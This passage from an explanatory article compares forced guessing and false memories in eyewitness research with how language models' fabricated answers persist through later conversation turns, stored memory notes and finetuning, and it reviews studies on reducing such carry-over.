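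The evidence for a looser criterion is good, but the evidence for a change in memory is less clear. The forced group's initial correct answers included lucky guesses, while people in the free group could decline to answer when their memory was weak. Forced participants could therefore recognise fewer of their correct answers a week later even if guessing had not harmed their memory. The researchers attribute part of the result to weaker memories behind the forced answers. Comparing the two groups on every question, including those the free group declined, would remove this problem.

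The film contained no right answers to the unanswerable questions, so for these the researchers calculated the sensitivity score by treating each participant's own invention as the item to be recognised and other people's common answers as the false ones. A lower score in the forced group therefore indicates a difference in memory, but not damage to the memory of the film. Forced participants were less attached to their own inventions than people who had answered voluntarily.

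When participants in either group had initially got a question wrong, a week later they accepted their own wrong answer 39% of the time and other common wrong answers 26% of the time. Saying or writing an answer may make it more convincing, but people presumably chose that answer because it already seemed right to them, which would produce a gap even if giving the answer had no effect.

### The size of the effect across experiments

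Riesthuis and colleagues searched for every experiment published between the end of 1997 and January 2022 that used the procedure. They found 19 studies and obtained usable figures from 12, with 1,387 participants and 25 separate effects. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations. If a control group averaged two false memories per person, with a standard deviation of two, an effect of this size would give the forced group an average of about 3.2. A randomly chosen member of the forced group would have more false memories than a randomly chosen member of the control group about two times in three.

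The average hides large differences between the comparisons:

| Comparison | Number of effects | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Forced answers against a control | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced answers against voluntary ones | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| Within the same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Between different people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
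| Children | 6 | 0.76 | −0.01 to 1.53 |
| Adults | 19 | 0.53 | 0.08 to 0.97 |

The negative figure comes from studies such as Pezdek's, which compared answers people invented because they had to respond with answers they invented even though they could have chosen "don't know". The voluntary inventions lasted better, which seems to suggest that forcing people to answer protects them from false memories. Riesthuis and colleagues consider this an unfair test of forcing, because the analysis left out everyone who sensibly declined to answer.

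Suppose, as an invented example, that interviewers ask 200 witnesses about the logo. The 100 who must answer all make one up, and 30 of them remember it as real a week later. Of the 100 who may decline, 20 make one up anyway, and 10 of those remember it as real. Forced inventions became false memories less often than voluntary ones (30% versus 50%), but forcing produced more false memories in total (30 versus 10). Someone choosing how to interview witnesses needs to compare the totals. People who volunteer an answer may have had a false memory before they answered, which would also explain why they stick to it.

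The result for comparisons between different people needs the same care. Riesthuis and colleagues found no significant effect in these comparisons and advise caution for that reason. But nine of the 18 effects come from comparisons with voluntary answers, which went in the opposite direction. If all the effects were weighted equally, which the meta-analysis does not do, the other nine would average between 0.7 and 1.0. It would be premature to conclude that the effect disappears when researchers compare separate groups. However, only 308 of the 1,387 participants were in studies that compared forced answers with a control.

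A more serious doubt is that the unanswerable question itself may mislead witnesses, since asking about the logo on a shirt implies that there was one. When a study compares invented details with new ones in the same witnesses, they have heard a question about the invented detail but not the new one, so the question alone could produce the difference. Two studies also had a group that nobody forced to answer, and those participants responded more often to unanswerable questions they had heard before than to new ones. Part of what researchers have attributed to forced answers is therefore probably an effect of misleading questions. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues note in *The misinformation effect* that psychologists regard that effect as robust but still debate its mechanisms, so this interpretation only partly explains the false memories.

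The results also vary too much to predict confidently what a new study would find. Riesthuis and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05. They found no clear sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, although seven of the 19 studies did not supply usable figures. They call for a direct replication of the 1998 experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis registered in advance, but none seems to have appeared since. Replications are rare in this field. *Open science practices in the false memory literature* (2024) examined 388 publications from 2015 to 2023 and found 15 replications.

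### What the option to decline saves and loses

Forcing an answer affects the quality of a witness's report long before a false memory forms. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, distinguish two ways to score a report. Quantity is the share of what happened that the witness reports correctly, and accuracy is the share of the report that is correct. In their example, a witness who correctly names three of the five people present scores 60% on quantity and 100% on accuracy. If the witness also names someone who was not there, quantity stays at 60% but accuracy falls to 75%.

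The two scores can differ only when the witness may decline to answer, because otherwise the number of answers equals the number of questions. An interviewer who forces answers therefore removes the witness's main way of making a report more accurate.

In three experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith measured how much forcing people to answer reduces their accuracy. They had noticed that eyewitness research favoured letting people recall events in their own words, while laboratory research consistently found that people remember more when they choose from a list. But people who recall freely can usually leave things out, whereas those who choose from a list usually have to answer every item. To separate the two factors, the researchers tested both recall and multiple choice, each with and without permission to skip.

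Permission to skip explained the whole advantage in accuracy. When participants could skip, recall and multiple choice were almost equally accurate. Accuracy was 61% to 89% higher than with forced answers for recall, and 15% to 38% higher for multiple choice. The smaller gain for multiple choice is unsurprising, since a forced guess from a short list is often right by luck.

Participants also adjusted their caution to the stakes. Under a moderate incentive, each wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so answering was worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Under a strict incentive, a single wrong answer forfeited all the winnings. Someone who was certain of nine answers would then risk nine payments to gain one, so a tenth answer was worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Under the strict incentive, participants gave fewer correct answers, but their accuracy rose substantially and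 a quarter of them made no errors.

How many correct answers witnesses lose by withholding some depends on how well they can tell their good memories from their bad ones. Suppose a witness has ten possible answers, six of them right. If the witness can tell exactly which four are wrong and withholds them, accuracy rises from 60% to 100% and no correct answer is lost. If the witness can't tell and withholds four at random, an average of 3.6 of the six remaining answers will be correct. The interviewer then loses 2.4 correct answers on average, and accuracy is still 60%.

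Real witnesses fall between these extremes, and some groups do worse than others. Sahakyan and Kelley (2003), in *Memory, monitoring, and control in the attainment of memory accuracy*, compared young and older adults in three experiments. Both groups became more accurate when they could decline to answer, but the older adults lost more correct answers because they were worse at judging which of their memories to trust. When older witnesses say "I don't know", they may therefore more often have remembered correctly.

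Koriat and Goldsmith review experiments that encouraged or required participants to recall additional items. The participants produced more, but most of the additions were wrong, and the number of correct items rose slightly or not at all. Paying people for each correct item did not generally help either. These experiments mostly used word lists, and a frightened or reluctant witness may hold back more than a student recalling words. Still, they offer little support for the idea that pressing an unsure witness will produce many more accurate memories.

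Witnesses who are unsure of an answer can honestly decline to give one or give a less precise one. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe how people control the precision of their answers. A witness who is unsure whether a car left at 4:10 or 4:25 can say "some time after four". If an interviewer insists on an exact time, the witness will probably give a wrong one instead of this true and useful answer.

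### Permitting "I don't know" in an interview

Riesthuis and colleagues advise police not to force people to answer questions they can't answer, and to ask open questions, such as "What happened next?", rather than closed or suggestive ones. They cite earlier research in which open questions produced longer, more detailed and more accurate reports. This is compatible with the older advice that Koriat and Goldsmith describe, which is to let witnesses tell the story in their own words before asking specific questions, and to trust the free account more.

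The 1994 results suggest that much of the danger of specific questions comes from having to answer them, so an interviewer who needs to ask about a shirt can reduce the risk by making clear that "I don't know" is acceptable. Even then, "What logo was on his shirt?" implies that there was a logo, so "Was there anything on his shirt?" is a less suggestive way to ask.

If the witness saw the shirt but is unsure, a forced guess might be right, and it might be the only lead the police have. But the interviewer usually does not know whether the question has an answer. If it has none, everything the witness supplies will be false, and the witness may sincerely remember some of it months later. A guess is therefore useful mainly when detectives can check it, for example against a camera recording.

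Riesthuis and colleagues' example of the worst outcome is Paul Ingram, an American whose two daughters accused him of sexual abuse. Over months of interrogation, police officers and his pastor encouraged him to recall the alleged abuse, and he also underwent hypnosis. Riesthuis and colleagues say he formed false memories of abusing his daughters. He confessed, later recanted, and received a 20-year sentence. The case combines forced answers with hypnosis, authority and repetition, so it can't show the effect of any one of them. It resembles the laboratory results on confirmation more than those on a single forced guess, because the people around him kept encouraging the accounts he gave.

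A contaminated memory appears to be difficult to repair. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) trained people to pay attention to the sources of their memories, but this did not reduce false memory reports. Interviewers therefore have good reason to prevent witnesses from inventing answers, and to avoid saying "that's right" when a witness has only guessed.

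## Whether a fabricated answer contaminates what a model says later

Fabricating an answer leaves no false memory in a language model, because answering a question does not change its parameters. A witness who has to invent a logo, by contrast, may later remember seeing it. If a chatbot gives a false date of birth, that date is gone when the user opens a new conversation. The model may well invent a date again, perhaps the same one, but only because it still lacks the right one.

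A fabricated answer can still influence later answers in three ways. It remains in the text of the current conversation. An assistant may save it in its notes and load those notes into later conversations. A developer may also train a model on text that includes it, which does change the parameters.

### Later in the same conversation

A model's input for each reply is the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A date it made up in the first reply becomes part of the input for the second, in the same form as a correct date.

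*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a wrong answer can lead a model to make further false claims. It introduced three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then explained it with at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. In most cases, then, the models had the knowledge to avoid the false claim but made it because it fitted the answer they had already given. Both models are long out of date, and a model that reasons at length before answering has more opportunity to discard a wrong answer.

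Altering the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies had little effect on the rest, but an explanation has to fit the answer it explains.

Errors within a long answer cluster in some open models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared how often a claim was unsupported after a supported claim and after an unsupported one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the rate was 74% after a supported claim and 1.08 times as high after an unsupported one, which works out to about 80%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate was 29% after a supported claim and 1.71 times as high after an unsupported one, or about 50%. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was more reliable in both situations, though its errors clustered more strongly.

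Errors can cluster without one causing the next, since an answer may reach a part of the subject where the model is weak. To test for causation, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the choice of words between an unsupported claim and the claim after it. This prevented 21% to 60% of the errors in the second claim. The result favours a causal link, but the adjustment relies on the stronger model's probabilities, so it may have added some of that model's knowledge to the answer.

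Follow-on errors were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on them than on the first error in a run. Once a false claim is in the text, the sampled answers all continue from it and tend to agree with one another.

The evidence is weaker across several turns. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started conversations from 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions per conversation, and every prompt required the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims. Error rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine but fell in programming, apparently because the programming conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing one function.

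The team attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they report that some false references from the first turn reappeared later. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166), with Claude Opus 4.5 near the bottom at 3.9%. Most false references therefore did not reappear, and those that did may not have come from the conversation, because a model can produce the same false reference twice independently. Follow-up questions may also be harder than opening ones, which could explain the rise. Asking each follow-up once after the original reply and once after a corrected version would separate these explanations.

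### Whether a user's agreement makes it worse

Interviewers who confirmed witnesses' inventions made false memories more common. A user who replies "Yes, that's right" could have a similar effect on a model, because the reply adds a second endorsement of the invention to the text that the model continues. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a mechanism that would produce this effect, in which a false premise or a series of wrong answers in the prompt strengthens the learned association between the prompt's words and the false output. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with Elton John. The paper does not test whether a user's confirmation has this effect.

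*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with an experiment on follow-up questions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each and planted one error about the user, such as a false preference or plan, in the assistant's third reply. They also wrote a correct but otherwise nearly identical version of each false reply. A language model playing the user saw one of the two replies and asked the next question, while the assistant's memory module separately received either the false or the correct reply. Each conversation therefore had four versions, with the error shown to the model playing the user, the memory module, both or neither.

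The error did carry over through the user's questions. If the assistant gets a plan wrong and the user's next question assumes the wrong plan, the assistant is then answering a question with a false premise. For most kinds of error, this effect was smaller than that of the stored memory, though it mattered more for errors about plans and routines.

A follow-up question that assumes something false resembles tacit agreement, but it is not explicit confirmation. The design of the witness experiments could easily be adapted to language models. After the model invented an answer, the user would reply "Yes, that's correct" in one version and "OK" in the other, then ask the same question in both, one that depends on the invented answer.

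### Notes that carry an invention into new conversations

Many assistants now keep notes on their users. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a program extracts short statements from the conversation, after each turn in ChatGPT and at the end of a session in Claude. In the simplest setup, it puts the whole list into the prompt of every new conversation, before the user's question. A fabrication saved this way therefore carries over into later conversations. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) adds that agents tend to treat whatever is in memory as accurate without checking it.

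Memory systems often save fabricated details. For *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) generated long conversations for 20 fictional users and had the assistant insert false remarks that the user neither confirmed nor denied. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

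These are the results for five commercial or open memory systems on the shorter version of the test:

| Memory system | True details stored | False remarks stored | Later questions answered correctly | Later questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 35% | 30% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 53% | 19% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 44% | 55% | 19% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 54% | 22% |
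| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 67% | 15% |

Memobase stored the fewest false remarks mainly because it stored so little overall. MemOS stored the most false remarks yet gave the fewest false answers, presumably because it had also kept most of the true details needed to answer the questions. *HaluMem* scores storage and answering separately and doesn't trace individual remarks from conversation to answer, so it can't show how many false answers came from stored false remarks. The conversations are also artificial, with false remarks planted on purpose, so the 19% to 55% range shows how poorly these systems filter such remarks, but not how often ordinary users end up with one in their notes.

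Xiao and colleagues' experiment followed a single error from reply to memory to later answers in two open models with 7 billion parameters. In the turn after the error, the models' ordinary replies contained it 58 and 64 percentage points more often than in the same conversation without the error. Twelve turns after the error, the difference had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

Part of this decline occurs because the conversation changes subject. When the researchers asked directly about the false detail in the first turn after the error, the differences were 94 and 77 points, and direct questions still elicited the error after it had largely disappeared from ordinary replies. A user could therefore mistake a change of subject for the end of the error.

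How long the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually faded in a design that rewrites a running summary after every turn, but remained for the rest of the conversation in one that saves each exchange as a separate entry and retrieves the three most relevant. Xiao and colleagues based these figures only on the conversations in which the error entered memory, 125 and 120 out of 144. The errors also concerned facts about the user, which the model could not have looked up or learned in training. A stored error about a famous person might have less influence, because it would compete with what the model learned in training.

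Agents that carry out tasks may store rules as well as facts. An agent that fails to find a mug might note that mugs are never in cupboards, and then change where it looks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting such a rule may not remove its influence. By then the agent has acted on the rule, and it may infer the same false rule again when it draws new lessons from records of those actions. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but cannot prove it.

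They also compared four kinds of memory in simulated household, shopping and science tasks, with three models. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, agents that kept only the raw records of their actions and the results succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept only the rules and 49.3% for those that kept both. The best method, at 59.9%, kept the raw records, wrote fresh guidance for each task when past results suggested it would help, and discarded the guidance afterwards. It also chose among several types of guidance, so discarding the guidance may not explain its whole advantage. Comparing records alone with records plus rules better isolates the effect of the rules. Adding them lowered the success rate on average, although it helped one of the three models on two of its three sets of tasks. These figures measure success at tasks, not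 the truth of statements.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Training can teach a model a particular falsehood, which the model may then repeat. It can also teach a model to fabricate, meaning to give a specific answer whether or not it has a basis for it. A model can learn to fabricate even from training text in which every statement is true.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers from the model to each factual question, and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then finetuned copies of the model on equally sized sets of questions with true answers, varying the share of unknown facts. The test used other questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

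The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them its answers to other questions got worse. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the set is unknown. If training stops when the model has learned the known half and none of the rest, the equation gives an accuracy of about 40.5%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, accuracy drops to 36.4%.

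Long training alone does not explain the loss. When the model trained on facts it already got right some of the time, continuing to the end barely changed its overall accuracy (43.6% to 43.2%). When it trained only on unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

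Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to produce answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Later work suggests the habit is somewhat narrower. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them, then finetuned it on questions. For one type of fact, such as the university, the questions covered only people the model had never encountered. Its accuracy on that type of fact fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about, and it also did worse on real-world questions.

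The finetuned model gave less attention to the person's name in the question, where attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. Accuracy also dropped by 17% to 19% on tasks phrased like the training task, whether or not they meant the same thing, but by only 6% to 7% on tasks phrased differently. So the model may have learned to answer from the phrasing of the question without using the name, which would produce plausible but arbitrary answers to similarly phrased questions.

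A finance experiment appears to show both kinds of damage at once. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, finetuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing and had it summarise 240 texts. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries was invented. The original model invented sums in 0.8% of these summaries, and the finetuned model did so in 96.7%. Training on professional style, without additional practice in arithmetic, produced this general habit of fabricating.

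Particular figures also recurred. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the finetuned model's summaries, whatever the text was about. "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% of the summaries from a version with additional training on financial questions and calculations. The original model never produced either figure. Li and Liu conclude that the models had memorised stock phrases and amounts. Finding the same amounts in the training examples would confirm this. Without that evidence, the repetition could instead result from how the models generated text. The researchers set them to choose the most probable next token every time, which could lead a model with no real figure to report to produce the same arbitrary number repeatedly.

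They also conclude that the training in calculation made fabrication worse, because the share of all summaries with an invented sum rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. But on texts without amounts, that share fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The increase came entirely from texts with amounts, where the automatic detector sometimes mistook a correctly copied figure for an invention.

None of these three experiments involved training a model on answers it had invented under pressure. Together, their results make it likely that such training would do harm, but they do not show whether the model would adopt the specific inventions, become more likely to invent answers, or both.

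### How far the comparison with witnesses holds

People and models both give false answers when they can't decline, as GPT-5-mini did when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. For witnesses, the danger is that the forced answer lasts. It isn't known whether this also happens in models, because the tests of conversations and memory described above did not compare forced inventions with voluntary ones. It isn't obvious which would last longer. The words "make your best guess" stay in the conversation and mark the answer as a guess, while a voluntary invention has no such mark. But that difference disappears if a memory system saves the answer without the instruction.

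A plausible counterpart to an interviewer's feedback is a user telling the model "yes, that's right." Models evidently respond to false premises from users, but the effect of this explicit confirmation has not been measured. Memory systems can store a remark without it, and those in *HaluMem* stored many that the user had not commented on.

The results on delay suggest opposite effects in witnesses and models. Some witnesses correctly rejected an invented event after one week but reported it after eight. A model does not change as time passes, so the nearest equivalent to delay is the amount of conversation in between. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the error's influence shrank as the conversation went on. A separately stored entry does not fade or become more convincing.

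Loss of source is the closest match, but only outside the conversation. During a conversation, the model has a transcript showing that an invented detail came from its own reply. That information is lost when a memory system stores the assistant's remark about Mark as a fact about the user's friends. The result closely resembles a witness remembering a detail from the interview as part of the film, though here the cause is a program that recorded the content without the speaker. Training loses even more source information, because the parameters hold no list of which document each fact came from. A model could plausibly repeat a guess from its training text without marking it as a guess, but the finetuning experiments did not test this, since their training answers were not guesses.

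### Keeping an invention from coming back

A user who wants a guess can ask the model to label it as one, so that both can take the label into account later in the conversation. This precaution is reasonable but unproven, because the experiments on memory used unlabelled errors. If a program condenses the conversation into notes, the precaution works only if the notes keep the label, as in "Born 3 July (assistant's guess)".

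A memory system can save the source of each claim, including who said it and in which exchange. A rule that admits only what the user said or confirmed would have kept the unconfirmed remarks in *HaluMem* out of memory, but it would also have excluded useful things that the assistant had worked out correctly. *MemGuard* (2026) likewise argues for preventing contamination, and notes that most existing methods act only after a system has stored or retrieved something unreliable. The best available evidence for keeping sources is indirect. It comes from the agents that did better with raw records than with rules inferred from them. A raw record at least lets someone check what a conclusion was based on.

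The most useful evidence about conversations that already contain an invention comes from Xiao and colleagues, who planted an error and, with one of their two models, tried to repair it shortly afterward. Without any repair, direct questions brought out the error 17.8 percentage points more often than in clean conversations, averaged over the turns that followed. Restoring the correct version of the conversation reduced this gap to 12.9 points, and restoring the memory reduced it to 5.3. Restoring both reduced it to 0.3, which is unsurprising because almost nothing of the error then remains. Restoring the memory therefore helped more than restoring the conversation. Opening a new conversation is like restoring the conversation alone, so a user whose assistant has memory switched on should also look through the saved notes and delete the false one.

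In these repairs, the researchers replaced the false text. A user who types "that's wrong, it was Joseph" leaves the false claim in the conversation and adds a correction, which may work less well. Editing the earlier message, where the chatbot allows it, or starting a new conversation is closer to what the experiment tested. A new conversation is also a good place to check a doubtful claim, because the model has no earlier answer to justify. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify most of their own false claims when given them separately.

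Developers who train on generated text can reduce the damage in several ways. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown facts from the training set prevented most of the harm from long training, and that stopping early worked about as well. In a set where half the facts were unknown, they also tried replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With the original answers and early stopping, the model got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% right and 22% wrong overall. The change avoided roughly five errors for each correct answer it lost. Dang and colleagues left the unknown facts in but ended the training with facts the model already knew. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only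 on known facts, and even 5% helped considerably.

These methods sort training facts by whether they agree with the model's existing answers, not by whether they are true. If a model consistently gives the same false date and a developer adds that date to the training set, Gekhman and colleagues' procedure would class it as well known, because the model's samples all match it. A developer who trains on a model's own answers therefore also has to check each claim against outside sources.
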